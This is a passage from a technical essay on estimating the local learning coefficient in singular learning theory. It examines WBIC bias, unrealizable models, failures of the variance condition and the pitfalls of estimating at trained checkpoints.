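| 6 | 36 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

The models of rank 1 and 2 are far from the true distribution. At rank 1, WBIC exceeded n times the empirical entropy by 17,900 on average, and λ log n accounts for only 34 of that. The misfit was therefore about 36 nats per sample, yet the mean estimate matched the theoretical value to two decimal places. Across datasets, the standard deviation was 1,081 for WBIC but 0.19 for the estimate, so sampling variation in the misfit also cancels.

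The models that are too small have simple coefficients because they use their full rank to capture the strongest components of the true map, which leaves no idle hidden dimensions. For any invertible H × H matrix G, replacing A by GA and B by BG⁻¹ leaves the product BA unchanged, so H² of the 12H directions are flat. The loss rises quadratically in all the remaining directions, and λ is half their number, H(12 − H)/2. Such a model is regular up to symmetry, and using coordinates on the set of rank-H matrices near the best fit shows that relatively finite variance holds too. The argument requires the weakest component the model keeps to be stronger than the strongest one it drops, because otherwise different maps tie for the best fit.

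Some symmetries are even easier to handle. For example, swapping the components of a mixture gives separate copies of the optimum, as Watanabe (2009) notes in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*. The posterior looks the same around each copy, so one can treat the optimum as unique.

Models that are too large do have hidden dimensions with nothing to fit. At rank 5 there are two, and the loss is flat as long as their contributions to BA vanish. The contributions can vanish in several ways that meet at a singularity, as in the toy model with θ = uv.

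The estimates for ranks 4, 5 and 6 are too low by 0.31, 0.26 and 0.47. The standard errors of these means are all below 0.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Multiplicity (m) explains part of the shortfall. When m = 2, it lowers the scaled excess loss by about 1/log(nβ), and nβ was only about 80. With that correction, the two-temperature formula predicts a shortfall of about 0.27, which is most of the gap at rank 4 and over half of it at rank 6. But rank 5 has m = 1 and falls short by almost as much as rank 4, so other terms smaller than log n must matter too, as Watanabe acknowledges.

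The experiment is good evidence that misfit alone does not harm the estimate. It is weaker evidence about neural networks on real data, because no model tested was both wrong and degenerate beyond its symmetries. The models of rank 1 and 2 were wrong, and those of rank 4 to 6 were degenerate in this way.

### The singular fluctuation and the bias of WBIC

The bounded remainder in Watanabe's theorem has a systematic part, which depends on a second constant called the singular fluctuation, ν. As the parameter varies over the tempered posterior, so does the log likelihood of each sample. The functional variance V is the sum of these variances over the n samples, and ν is the limit of β/2 times its expected value. In the regular case, Watanabe's 2009 paper gives

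ν = tr(IJ⁻¹)/2

where J is again the Hessian of the population loss and I the matrix of per-sample gradients, both at w0. If the model is also realizable, the two matrices are equal and ν = λ = d/2. If the model is wrong, the two constants generally differ.

A Gaussian with variance 1 and unknown mean w shows how. Fit it to n samples from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². Here J = 1 and I = σ², so λ = 1/2 and ν = σ²/2. With a flat prior, the tempered posterior is a Gaussian around the sample mean x̄ with variance 1/(nβ), and the LLC estimate with the reference loss at w0 = 0 is

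λ̂ = 1/2 − βnx̄²/2

Since nx̄² averages σ², the estimate averages λ − βν. With σ² = 4 and a thousand samples, this is 0.21 instead of 0.5.

In *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019), Imai shows that the same shift occurs in singular models. On average, WBIC is lower than nL_n(w0) + λ log n by ν, so Imai estimates ν from the functional variance and adds it back. For two regression models of the strength of pine timber, fitted to 42 specimens, the exact log marginal likelihoods are −310.1 and −301.7. WBIC, with its sign reversed, gave −308.1 and −299.3, and the corrected version gave −310.1 and −300.8.

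Read literally, Imai's assumptions cover only the realizable case, because they require the divergence from q to the model to reach zero. But Watanabe (2010) derives the same −ν term at a fixed β for renormalizable problems, realizable or not. The correction should therefore also apply to the unrealizable case, with p0 in place of q.

The choice of reference parameter can also remove the shift. In the Gaussian example, taking the reference loss at x̄, which minimizes the empirical loss, gives exactly 1/2. This works less well in singular models. Watanabe warns that their empirical minimum can lie much further below nL_n(w0) than in regular models, so using it as the reference can push the estimate too high. Lau and colleagues use the trained parameter and acknowledge that this uses the same data twice, but they saw no adverse effects in their experiments. Both biases are proportional to β,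 so they shrink as n grows with nβ held fixed.

### Imai's variance estimator

Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, avoids the reference loss with a single temperature. Differentiating Watanabe's theorem with respect to β gives

λ̂ = β² Var_β[nL_n(w)]

where Var_β is the variance over the tempered posterior. This is what the two-temperature formula becomes as β1 and β2 approach each other. Any constant in the loss leaves the variance unchanged, so the misfit cancels here as well.

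Imai compared the estimators on a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to data from a single Gaussian, for which λ = 0.75. The variance estimator averaged 0.835 with 50 samples and 0.764 with 1,000. The estimator that uses two separate runs, at 1/log n and 2/log n, averaged 0.863 and 0.777 at the same sample sizes. Averaging the variance estimator over 100 datasets cut its standard deviation from about 0.14 to 0.013 but did not change its bias.

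Reweighting a single run did much worse, averaging 1.03 with 1,000 samples. When the second temperature was only 10% away from the first, the average rose to 1.43. This is puzzling because reweighting across such a small gap should give nearly the same result as the variance estimator on the same samples. The implementation may be at fault, since Watanabe's reweighted estimates for reduced rank regression were accurate.

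Imai's simulations all use realizable models. When the model is wrong, the variance estimator has the same theoretical basis as the two-temperature formula, but it lacks a test like Watanabe's at ranks 1 and 2.

### What λ still predicts

The free energy expansion keeps its form when the model is wrong, so λ log n remains the penalty for complexity. If one region of parameter space has a lower λ and another has a lower loss, the posterior concentrates on the first when n is small and on the second when n is large. Chen and colleagues confirmed such a switch between polygons in their autoencoder, using the coefficients they had derived.

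Prediction is more complicated. The Bayes generalization loss is the loss on fresh data when one averages the model's predictions over the posterior. At β = 1, Watanabe's results for the regular and the renormalizable cases give

expected generalization loss = L(w0) + λ/n + o(1/n)

expected training loss = L(w0) + (λ − 2ν)/n + o(1/n)

λ determines how far the averaged prediction is from the best the model can do, while the gap between training and test loss is 2ν/n. In the regular case, 2ν equals tr(IJ⁻¹), the penalty that the Takeuchi information criterion uses to correct for misspecification.

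The Gaussian example shows why σ² affects only one of these. Error in the sample mean raises the expected test loss by σ²/(2n). Averaging over the posterior widens the predicted distribution slightly, which lowers the loss from the data's spread by the same σ²/(2n) but also adds 1/(2n). The net increase is therefore 1/(2n), which equals λ/n. The expected test loss exceeds the expected training loss by σ²/n.

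Predicting with x̄ alone, without averaging, gets no benefit from the widening. The expected test loss is L(w0) + σ²/(2n), or L(w0) + ν/n. When σ² = 4, the excess over L(w0) is four times λ/n. A trained network is also a single point in parameter space, so λ/n should not be used to predict its generalization error.

The ratio E[f²]/E[f] indicates how much this matters. In the regular case, the ratio is approximately 2ν/λ over samples from a posterior at small β. A ratio of 2 is consistent with ν = λ, and a ratio of 8 suggests ν = 4λ.

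For some singular models, ν is known exactly. In *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*, Yamada and Watanabe (2011) consider realizable models whose excess loss behaves like a sum of g squared products of parameters, where no parameter appears in more than one product. They prove that λ = ν = g/2 and m = d − g + 1. The toy model θ = uv with noise of variance 1 is the case g = 1, d = 2. With noise of variance σ², the same calculation still gives λ = 1/2 but ν = σ²/2.

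Murfet and colleagues looked for the 1/n law in small networks. They froze the early layers after training, sampled the 18 weights of the last two, and fitted the generalization error as a straight line in 1/n. With realizable data, R² was above 0.95 for all four architectures. With unrealizable data, it was 0.97 and 0.85 for the two shallower networks but 0.14 and 0.09 for the two deeper ones. The slopes are imperfect estimates of λ because the frozen layers had also learned from the data. One unrealizable slope was 11.1, above the maximum λ of 9 for 18 sampled weights.

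### Whether λ ≤ d/2 needs realizability

That limit of 9 is half the number of parameters, or d/2. Even when the model is wrong, λ cannot exceed d/2 if the optimum is in the interior of the parameter space, the population loss is twice continuously differentiable there, and the prior is positive. Murfet and colleagues state this bound for singular models "if realisability holds", but these conditions do not require realisability.

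The proof is short. At an interior minimum the gradient is zero, so for some constant c

L(w) − L(w0) ≤ c‖w − w0‖²

near w0. Every parameter within a distance √(ε/c) of w0 therefore has an excess loss of at most ε. These parameters fill a ball whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so V(ε) cannot shrink faster than that, and λ is at most d/2. The true distribution enters only through L. The wrong models above obey the bound: Chen and colleagues' coefficients of 7 and 8.5 are below 9, and Watanabe's 5.5 and 10 are below 6 and 12.

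The bound λ ≤ d/2 also depends on the other conditions. If the loss is w on the interval from 0 to 1, the minimum is on the boundary and V(ε) = ε, so λ = 1 with a single parameter. A kink such as |w| also gives λ = 1. ReLU units need not cause this problem. In an example from Murfet and colleagues, the population loss has two continuous derivatives but not three, which is enough for the bound. The prior can also break the bound. Jeffreys' prior is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that it makes λ at least d/2.

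Symmetry gives a tighter bound by the same argument. If a smooth s-dimensional family of equally good parameters passes through w0, then λ ≤ (d − s)/2. In a ReLU network, the rescaling symmetry of each active hidden unit adds one to s. Murfet and colleagues' network has 21 parameters and five active hidden units, so its λ is at most 8, and they estimated it at 0.56.

An estimate above the bound shows that there is an error, for instance in the sampler or the reference loss. But an estimate far below it can also be wrong, and for a large network the bound is too loose to detect most errors.

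## How the estimate fails when the variance condition does not hold

All the convergence results above require relatively finite variance, which limits how much the loss difference f can fluctuate from sample to sample. Watanabe's 2010 paper on renormalizability gives a one-parameter model that violates this condition. The model is simple enough to solve almost completely, and it shows that an LLC estimate can be wrong even with a perfect sampler and unlimited data.

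### A curve that bends around the truth

The data are points (x, y) from a standard Gaussian centred on the origin of the plane. The model is also a Gaussian with unit variance, but its mean has to lie on the curve

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1))

where a is the only parameter. The curve never passes through the origin, so the true distribution is unrealizable. The squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve is a² + (a⁴ − a² + 1) = a⁴ + 1. The population loss is half of this plus a constant, so

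L(a) − L(0) = a⁴/2

The best parameter is a = 0, which puts the mean at (0, 1). The parameters with excess loss below ε fill an interval of length 2(2ε)^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

Near (0, 1) the curve almost coincides with the unit circle around the truth, so moving along it changes the model's distribution but hardly changes its distance from the truth. The divergence from the best distribution grows as a²/2, while the loss grows only as a⁴/2. For small a, E[f²] is about a², so the ratio E[f²]/E[f] is about 2/a². This ratio is 200 at a = 0.1 and 20,000 at a = 0.01, and it grows without bound as a approaches 0.

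Summing the loss differences over n samples gives

n[L_n(a) − L_n(0)] = na⁴/2 − √n a ξ1 − √n h(a) ξ2

Here ξ1 and ξ2 are √n times the sample averages of x and y. They are independent standard Gaussian variables. The function h(a) = √(a⁴ − a² + 1) − 1 is close to −a²/2, so the last term is much smaller than the one before it when a is small. Without it, the minimum of the empirical loss satisfies 2na³ = √n ξ1, or

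a* = (ξ1/(2√n))^(1/3)

Putting a* back into the formula shows that n times the empirical loss is lower there than at a = 0 by

(3/4) √n ξ1 a* ≈ 0.60 |ξ1|^(4/3) n^(1/3)

Under relatively finite variance, this gap stays bounded as n grows. In this example, it is about 60 when n is one million and ξ1 = 1.

The ordinary posterior at β = 1 gathers around a*, where the excess population loss is a*⁴/2, so a parameter drawn from it has an expected excess loss of about 0.16 n^(−2/3). Watanabe derives this n^(−2/3) learning curve, which replaces the usual 1/n. The constants in the paper are too large by a factor of 2^(4/3), apparently because of an algebra error, but the exponents are right. With a million samples, the excess is about 0.000016, while a 1/n law would give a value of order 0.000001.

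Averaging the predictions over the posterior instead gives an expected loss lower than L(0) by about the same amount. This is possible because the average of points on an arc lies inside the arc, which puts the averaged prediction closer to the truth than any distribution in the model. The functional variance grows as n^(1/3), so the singular fluctuation ν has no finite value, and there is no constant for Imai's correction to WBIC to add.

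### Applying the LLC estimator

Watanabe's paper predates the LLC estimator, and no published work seems to have applied the estimator to this example. The calculation below is original. It assumes a perfect sampler, no localizing Gaussian and ξ2 = 0.

The tempered posterior is proportional to exp(−nβ[a⁴/2 − aξ1/√n]). Measuring a in units of (nβ)^(−1/4), with a = s(nβ)^(−1/4), turns this into

exp(−s⁴/2 + τs), where τ = ξ1 (nβ)^(3/4)/√n

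Only τ now matters. At τ = 0 the distribution comes from a pure fourth power and the estimate is 1/4, as it should be. A larger τ tilts the distribution to one side. With the reference loss at a = 0, integration by parts gives

λ̂ = 1/4 − (3/4) τ E[s]

Numerical integration for ξ1 = 1 gives the following estimates, all of which should be 0.25.

| Samples n | β = 1/log n, reference at 0 | β = 1/log n, reference at a* | nβ = 100, reference at 0 | nβ = 100, reference at a* |
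|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | −0.8 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | −3.8 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 100 million | −14.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the standard temperature with a million samples, nβ is 72,400 and τ is 4.4. The estimate is −3.8 with the reference at the true optimum, and it gets worse with more data.

With the reference at a*, where training would end up, the estimate settles at 1/2, twice the true coefficient. It looks plausible because it is positive and matches the value for a regular model with one parameter. The tempered posterior has shrunk into a small quadratic bowl around a* that exists only because of the noise in this particular dataset. Imai's variance estimator and Watanabe's two-temperature formula do not use the reference loss, but they also tend to 1/2 because they are affected by the same bowl.

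### How large nβ can be

When τ is small, E[s] is about 0.48τ, so

λ̂ ≈ 1/4 − 0.36 ξ1² (nβ)^(3/2)/n

The error is negligible only if nβ is well below n^(2/3). With a million samples, n^(2/3) is 10,000, and nβ must be below about 1,700 to keep the error under 10% at ξ1 = 1. The standard choice nβ = n/log n exceeds n^(2/3) when n is above about 100. The neglected variable ξ2 adds an error of about 0.12 ξ2√β, which is no larger than the noise in a well-behaved problem.

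The same reasoning works for milder and more severe violations. Suppose that for some constants K and κ ≥ 1

E[f²] ≤ K · E[f]^(1/κ)

Learning theorists call this a Bernstein condition, and *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives it in this form. Relatively finite variance is the case κ = 1, and Watanabe's example has κ = 2. The tempered posterior mostly visits parameters with an excess loss of about 1/(nβ). There, the noise in nβL_n has a size of about

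nβ · √((nβ)^(−1/κ)/n)

This is small when nβ is well below n^(κ/(2κ−1)). The threshold is n for κ = 1 and n^(2/3) for κ = 2, and it approaches √n as κ grows.

The exponent also appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected loss of tempered posteriors. For classifiers, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) derives a bound that is the sum of two terms. The first falls as d/(nβ), because a colder posterior is less spread out, and the second rises as β^(κ/(κ−1)), because a colder posterior follows the noise more closely. The sum is smallest when nβ is proportional to n^(κ/(2κ−1)), and the excess loss then falls as n^(−κ/(2κ−1)), which for κ = 2 is Watanabe's n^(−2/3). According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, no method can improve on these rates in the worst case.

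Those results are for bounded losses, but a Gaussian model's loss is unbounded. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) obtains the same rates for unbounded losses under additional conditions. The agreement is good evidence that the thresholds are not specific to one curve in the plane.

Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) explain in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* that a convex set of predictors allows a 1/n rate under squared loss or log loss, whatever the true distribution is. If the set is not convex, minimizing the empirical loss cannot guarantee that rate for every true distribution. Watanabe's Gaussians do not form a convex set, because a mixture of two of them is not in the model. The distributions that a neural network can represent do not generally form one either. The slow rate is therefore possible for a network, but whether it occurs depends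 on the data.

### A circle of equally good distributions

The failure is more extreme when essential uniqueness does not hold. Suppose the true distribution is the same, but the model's mean can be any point (r cos θ, r sin θ) on a circle of radius r around the true mean. Every θ is then optimal because the population loss is the same for all of them, but different points on the circle give different distributions. The volume V(ε) doesn't shrink as ε goes to zero, so λ = 0.

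The empirical loss is not constant. If R and φ are the length and direction of the vector (ξ1, ξ2), then

nL_n(θ) = constant − √n r R cos(θ − φ)

The noise is of order √n, and the population loss does not rise to offset it. The noise is negligible in the tempered posterior only if nβrR/√n is small, so nβ has to be well below √n.

With a million samples, r = R = 1 and nβ = 72,400, the sampled parameters stay close to the direction of the sample mean. The estimate is 0.5 when the reference is in that direction, −72 when it is a quarter-turn away and −144 when it is on the opposite side. At nβ = 100, all three estimates are within about 0.1 of zero. If the optimal means formed an s-dimensional sphere instead of a circle, the estimate at the empirical minimum would approach s/2, so the spurious contribution could be large in a large model.

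Even when the variance condition fails, the threshold is at least of order √n if f has finite variance, because a sum of n independent terms fluctuates by about √n. The constant multiplying √n still matters. On the circle the threshold is √n/(rR), and for a language model it would be lower if whole contexts differ greatly in how their losses respond to a change of parameters.

### Several isolated optima

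Sometimes the tied distributions are separate points. Nagayasu (2024), in *Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network*, a thesis from the Tokyo Institute of Technology, derives the free energy for this case. The theorem relaxes the variance condition. For each parameter w, the bound need only hold relative to one of the optimal parameters, where the usual condition demands it for all of them. The expected free energy is then

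E[F_n] = nL(w0) − μ√n + λ̄ log n − (m̄ − 1) log log n + O(1)

The constant μ arises because some optimal distributions fit a given dataset better than others by chance. These differences are of order √n, and the posterior concentrates around the distribution that fits best. The constant μ is the expected size of that distribution's chance advantage, which is the mean of the largest of several correlated Gaussian variables. The coefficient λ̄ is an average of the learning coefficients at the different optima, with each optimum weighted by its probability of fitting best, and m̄ is the same weighted average of the multiplicities. Nagayasu gives the proof for a finite number of optimal distributions.

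The expected generalization loss is L(w0) − μ/(2√n) to leading order, so it rises as the dataset grows. With little data, the posterior can give more weight to whichever optimum fits the sample, and its averaged prediction does better than any single optimum, but this advantage shrinks as n increases.

Nagayasu tested both formulas. One experiment fitted a sigmoid curve σ(ax + b) to a symmetric function that rises, stays flat and then falls. The rising sigmoid with a = 5.13 and the falling one with a = −5.13, both with b = 7.71, fit equally well. For sample sizes from 100 to 600, Nagayasu averaged the free energy over 10,000 to 60,000 datasets. The difference between this average and the theoretical value stayed about the same size as the sample size grew, as expected from the bounded remainder.

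The other experiment fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to data from four Gaussians at the corners of a square. Rotating the best fit by a quarter-turn gives another best fit. The average test loss rose from 2.569 with 100 samples to 2.586 with 500. Each average has a standard error of 0.011, so a rise of 0.018 is only weak support for the theorem.

When the optima are isolated, restricting the estimate to a small ball around one of them removes the problem. The two sigmoids are more than 10 apart in parameter space, and the loss is regular around each. Each ball therefore contains a single optimal distribution, so the LLC is 1 and the usual theory applies inside it. The √n term affects the global free energy and determines the optimum on which the posterior concentrates, but it doesn't affect the local estimate as long as the sampler stays in the basin of the chosen optimum.

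On the circle, by contrast, every ball around an optimum, however small, contains an arc of tied distributions. Watanabe's curve has only one optimum, but the variance bound fails arbitrarily close to it, so restricting to a small ball around it doesn't help either.

Strong localization can still reduce the harm from noise. Cai calculates that the estimate is exactly −(nβ)²h²‖g‖² for a loss with constant slope g and a localizing Gaussian of width h. If the slope is sampling noise of size 1/√n, this equals −(nβ)²h²/n, which is small when nβ is well below √n/h. Reducing h therefore raises the limit on nβ. But if the Gaussian is narrower than the near-optimal region at that nβ, the estimate will mainly reflect the Gaussian.

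### What fails and what survives

The learning coefficient survives as a volume exponent of the population loss, and an estimate at a sufficiently small nβ still recovers it.

What fails is the connection between λ and the free energy, and with it the justification for the estimator at β = 1/log n. On Watanabe's curve, the approximations used above give

E[F_n] = nL(0) − 0.49 n^(1/3) + (1/3) log n + O(1)

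The largest correction is now a power of n, and the coefficient of log n is 1/3 although λ is 1/4. The coefficient differs from λ because the free energy integrates over all inverse temperatures up to β = 1. As log(nβ) runs from 0 to log n, the posterior's shape depends on the true fourth power for the first two-thirds of the range and on the quadratic bowl for the rest. The coefficient is therefore 1/4 · 2/3 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/3. WBIC samples at a single temperature in the last third, so its coefficient is 1/2.

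A correct estimate of λ is therefore less useful when the variance condition fails. It still describes the geometry of the population loss, but when two regions fit equally well, the posterior may not favour the one with the lower λ. A region that can fit the noise gains a term of order n^(1/3) or √n, which outweighs any difference in λ log n once n is large enough.

The relation between training and test loss still holds in Watanabe's example. On average, the Bayes generalization loss equals the training loss plus β times the functional variance divided by n, up to terms smaller than n^(−2/3). The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates test loss from the training data, relies on this relation. Nagayasu leaves open whether WAIC and WBIC remain valid when there are several optimal distributions.

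### Signs of failure

A negative estimate is the most obvious sign of this failure. Lau and colleagues attribute negative estimates to a parameter that is not near a local minimum, or to a chain that has moved into a region of lower loss. They suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a stronger pull towards w*. On Watanabe's curve, these changes would only hide the problem, because even a perfect sampler returns −3.8. The appropriate remedy there is to lower nβ. However, a trained network is usually close to an empirical minimum, so the failure may never produce a negative estimate.

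Another sign that the condition fails is that the estimate drifts as n grows. With w* and β log n held fixed, the estimate should converge as the dataset grows, but at the optimum of Watanabe's curve it goes from −0.8 to −14.5. Retraining on each larger dataset hides this drift because the reference point moves to the new a*. When retraining, it is better to hold nβ fixed as n grows. At nβ = 10,000, the estimate at a* is 0.56 with 100,000 samples and 0.27 with 100 million, whereas for an ordinary Gaussian mean it is 0.5 at both sizes.

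The most informative check is to keep the parameter fixed and compute the estimate on different subsets of the data. If a million samples with ξ1 = 1 determine a*, the estimate at a* on those samples is 0.54. It is −1.2 on another million samples with ξ1 = 0, and −11 on a million with ξ1 = −1. For an ordinary Gaussian mean, going from ξ = 1 to ξ = −1 lowers the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.36.

Comparing several held-out subsets with each other works best, because overfitting alone can make a held-out estimate differ from one on the training data. This comparison can also distinguish sampling noise from incomplete training, because incomplete training leaves a slope in the same direction in every subset.

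### Whether this happens in deep networks

No study appears to have demonstrated this failure in a deep network, and few could have detected it. The deep linear networks with known coefficients cannot show it because they are realizable. The ResNet18 experiments of Lau and colleagues could in principle show it. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 4,600, well above both n^(2/3) (about 1,360) and √n (about 220).

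Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand, and report that these were too rare to change the curves. They say they did not tune the sampler separately for each run, which is a plausible explanation. They do not report estimates on separate subsets of the data, so sampling noise is also a possible cause. Nagayasu notes a resemblance to deep double descent, in which a network's test loss can rise as the training set grows, but says the relation is unclear.

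The recent practice of fixing nβ at a few hundred gives some protection. With a million samples, nβ = 300 is below both thresholds, though √n is only about three times larger. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends a larger nβ to reduce bias, but on real data nβ should stay well below √n unless there is evidence that the variance condition holds. Here n is the number of independent samples used to compute the empirical loss.

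## Estimating at a trained network that is not at a minimum

In the theory, the LLC estimator is evaluated at a local minimum of the population loss. In practice, researchers evaluate it at a checkpoint, which is the set of weights saved from a training run. A checkpoint usually minimizes neither the population loss nor the empirical loss. Training may have stopped early, the noise in stochastic gradient descent keeps the weights moving, and weight decay pulls them away from the minimum.

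### A checkpoint above the floor of its basin

If the checkpoint's loss exceeds the lowest loss nearby by Δ, and the sampler can reach that lower loss, the estimate is too low by nβΔ because the estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint. A gap of 0.001 nats lowers the estimate by 72 at nβ = 72,400 and by 0.3 at nβ = 300.

The localizing Gaussian limits how far downhill the sampler can go. Suppose that along one direction the loss has slope g and curvature κ at the checkpoint. The sampled distribution is then a Gaussian with precision P = nβκ + γ, and the direction contributes

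nβκ/(2P) − ((nβg)²/P) · (1 − nβκ/(2P))

to the estimate. The first term approaches the usual 1/2 when nβκ is much larger than γ. The second term is the cost of the slope. Where the curvature dominates, this cost is nβ times the direction's share of Δ. Where the loss is nearly straight, it is (nβg)²/γ.

How much a given slope lowers the estimate therefore varies greatly with the settings. For estimates on the language model Pythia-6.9B, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* lists nβ = 10 and γ = 300. With these values, a slope g lowers the estimate by at most g²/3, unless the loss curves downwards. For their ResNet18 classifiers, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and an nβ of about 4,600. With those values, a slope of 0.001 along a direction with no curvature would lower the estimate by 21 once the sampler reached equilibrium. Their chains were much too short to reach equilibrium.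 After 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, the downhill drift lowers the estimate by only about 0.006. But short chains also miss much of the positive contribution from directions with a curvature well below 1, so such estimates depend on the chain length as well as on the network.

Weight decay leaves a slope in the loss even when training has converged. If w* minimizes the loss plus a penalty α‖w‖², the gradient of the loss alone at w* is −2αw*. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 with various penalties, sampled using the loss without the penalty, and found lower estimates for stronger penalties. They interpreted this as regularization making the network simpler. The leftover slope also grows with α and lowers the estimate, so it may explain part of the trend. Including the penalty in the sampled loss would remove this slope, but the estimate would then describe the penalized loss.

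### Training and scoring on the same data

Even a perfectly trained network minimizes the wrong function, because its parameter ŵ minimizes the empirical loss while the theory uses the population optimum w0. Let

G = n[L_n(w0) − L_n(ŵ)]

be the amount by which training has fitted the noise in its own data. Replacing w0 by ŵ as the reference raises the estimate by βG.

In a regular model, βG cancels the downward shift βν on average. If the model is also realizable, G averages d/2. In a singular model G can be far larger, as Watanabe warns, because it behaves like the maximum of a random function over the set of optimal parameters.

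For example, suppose the input falls into one of 1,000 equally likely cells. The model predicts a constant a in one cell and zero in all the others, and both a and the choice of cell are parameters. If the outputs are Gaussian noise with variance 1, the optimum is a = 0 in any cell, and λ = 1/2. Training picks the cell where the noise looks most like a signal, so G averages about 6, while d/2 is 1. With a million samples, a flat prior and β = 1/log n, the estimate averages 0.89 instead of 0.5. At nβ = 300, the bias is below 0.002.

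The localizing Gaussian can also help here by keeping the sampler in the chosen cell. If the sampler never leaves that cell, the estimate is 1/2 at either temperature, because the noise in the cell lowers the sampled losses and the reference loss by the same amount. The bias appears when the sampler moves to functions that fit the noise less well than the trained one.

Watanabe's warning also has exceptions. In the toy regression with θ = uv and matching noise, G averages 1/2, which is half of d/2. The two weights produce only one slope, θ, so they can fit noise in no more ways than a single weight could. G is large when there are many different functions to choose from, as with the 1,000 cells, and a large network can represent many of them.

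### Training data or held-out data

Held-out data avoid the double use but put the checkpoint on a slope. Suppose a regular model reaches its exact minimum on n training samples, and someone then computes the estimate on n′ fresh ones. The fresh samples have their own minimum a short distance away, and with a weak localizing Gaussian the estimate averages

λ − nβ · ν · (1/n + 1/n′)

where nβ stands for the single number used in sampling. In the realizable case ν = λ. With a million samples in each set, the held-out estimate is then 14% too low at nβ = 72,400 and 0.06% too low at nβ = 300. A held-out set of only 2,000 samples makes it 15% too low even at nβ = 300.

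Networks that see their data many times can overfit much more than this. Cai trained MNIST digit classifiers for 100 epochs, and the final training loss was 0.016 while the test loss was 0.075. Such a network is overconfident on new images, so less confident predictions would close part of this gap. At nβ = 300, the held-out estimate falls by 3 for every 0.01 nats by which the sampler lowers the held-out loss.

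An estimate on training data includes the curvature that comes from memorized examples. The loss on held-out data is closer to the population loss of the theory, but the checkpoint is further from a minimum of it. Lau and colleagues used a validation set for their small language model. For a network that has seen its data repeatedly, reporting both estimates is useful, because a large difference between them shows that overfitting matters at that nβ.

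The sampled losses and the reference loss must come from the same data. Combining sampled losses on the test set with a reference loss on the training set adds nβ times the generalization gap to the estimate. In Cai's networks at nβ = 300, this would add about 18.

### Classifiers whose loss has no minimum

The cross-entropy of a classifier that fits every label has no minimum, and therefore no LLC. The estimator still returns a number, but that number depends on when training stopped.

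The loss can be modelled as e^(−w) along the direction that scales up the network's outputs. With nβ = 4,600 and γ = 1, as for ResNet18, this direction contributes −43 to an equilibrated sampler's estimate if training stopped at a loss of 0.01, and −0.04 if it stopped at 0.0001. The contribution tends to zero with further training. The other directions' contributions also shrink, because the gradient and curvature of cross-entropy vanish as the predicted probabilities approach 1. An estimate at a fixed nβ can therefore fall just because the network has become more confident.

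This matters for the ResNet18 comparisons, in which most runs reached a training loss of nearly zero. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The pattern is consistent across their settings, but differences in the networks' confidence could contribute to it. Comparing checkpoints at equal training loss would help to show whether they do.

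A low training loss limits the underestimate, because cross-entropy cannot be negative and so Δ on the training data is at most the training loss. The estimate is too low by at most nβ times the training loss, which is less than 0.5 for a loss of 0.0001 and nβ = 4,600. For a language model, this bound is not small, because the loss stays far above zero.

### What the validation experiments cover

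The main test used deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose learning coefficients follow from a theorem by Miki Aoyagi. Lau and colleagues divided the test into six size classes, with 54 to 100 runs in each. They reduced the rank of many weight matrices so that the networks were degenerate to different degrees. The two smallest classes used n = 10⁵ samples and the others n = 10⁶, all at β = 1/log n. They computed the estimate once at the true parameter and once at a parameter found by 50,000 steps of gradient descent. Both sets of estimates followed the theoretical values closely across all sizes.

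Lau and colleagues cite agreement at the trained parameters as their reason for not worrying about using the data twice. But the outputs in this experiment contained no noise. The true parameter therefore fits the data perfectly, so training has nothing to overfit and G is zero. The test shows that gradient descent gets close enough to a minimum for the estimator to work, but not what happens when a network has fitted noise.

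The theoretical values are also global learning coefficients, whereas the estimates are local. Lau and colleagues expect the two to be close in these networks but do not prove it. The tests used nβ of about 8,700 and 72,400, far above the 10 or 300 used in recent work on language models.

In a second experiment, Lau and colleagues checked the sampler by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses gradients from the full dataset and accepts or rejects each step so that it samples from exactly the right distribution in the long run. The model was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, and the same network generated the data, again without noise. The two samplers gave similar estimates for every dataset size from 100 to 100,000, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at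 Scale*, also report this comparison and explain that it is needed because sampling with minibatch gradients is not formally guaranteed to be unbiased.

The agreement is good evidence that minibatches of 32 did not distort the estimate. It is weaker evidence that either sampler had explored the posterior, because both started at the true parameter and took steps of the same size. If both chains were too short, they would give the same wrong estimate.

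MALA's acceptance probability is also a useful diagnostic for SGLD. Lau and colleagues recommend choosing a step size that keeps the average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95. Their written instructions for adjusting the step size are backwards. The step size should be reduced if the average is below this range and can be increased if it is above.

For networks trained on real data, the evidence covers only how consistent the estimates are and how they compare with each other. Two-layer ReLU networks with 1.9 million parameters, trained 80 times on MNIST, gave estimates around 1,000 with little variation between runs. Networks trained with entropy-SGD, an optimizer that favours wide basins, had lower estimates than those trained with ordinary gradient descent, as Lau and colleagues had predicted. This supports using the estimate to rank similar networks, but it doesn't show that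 the values themselves are accurate, because the ranking would be the same if every estimate were half the true value.

### Modes and the effective true distribution

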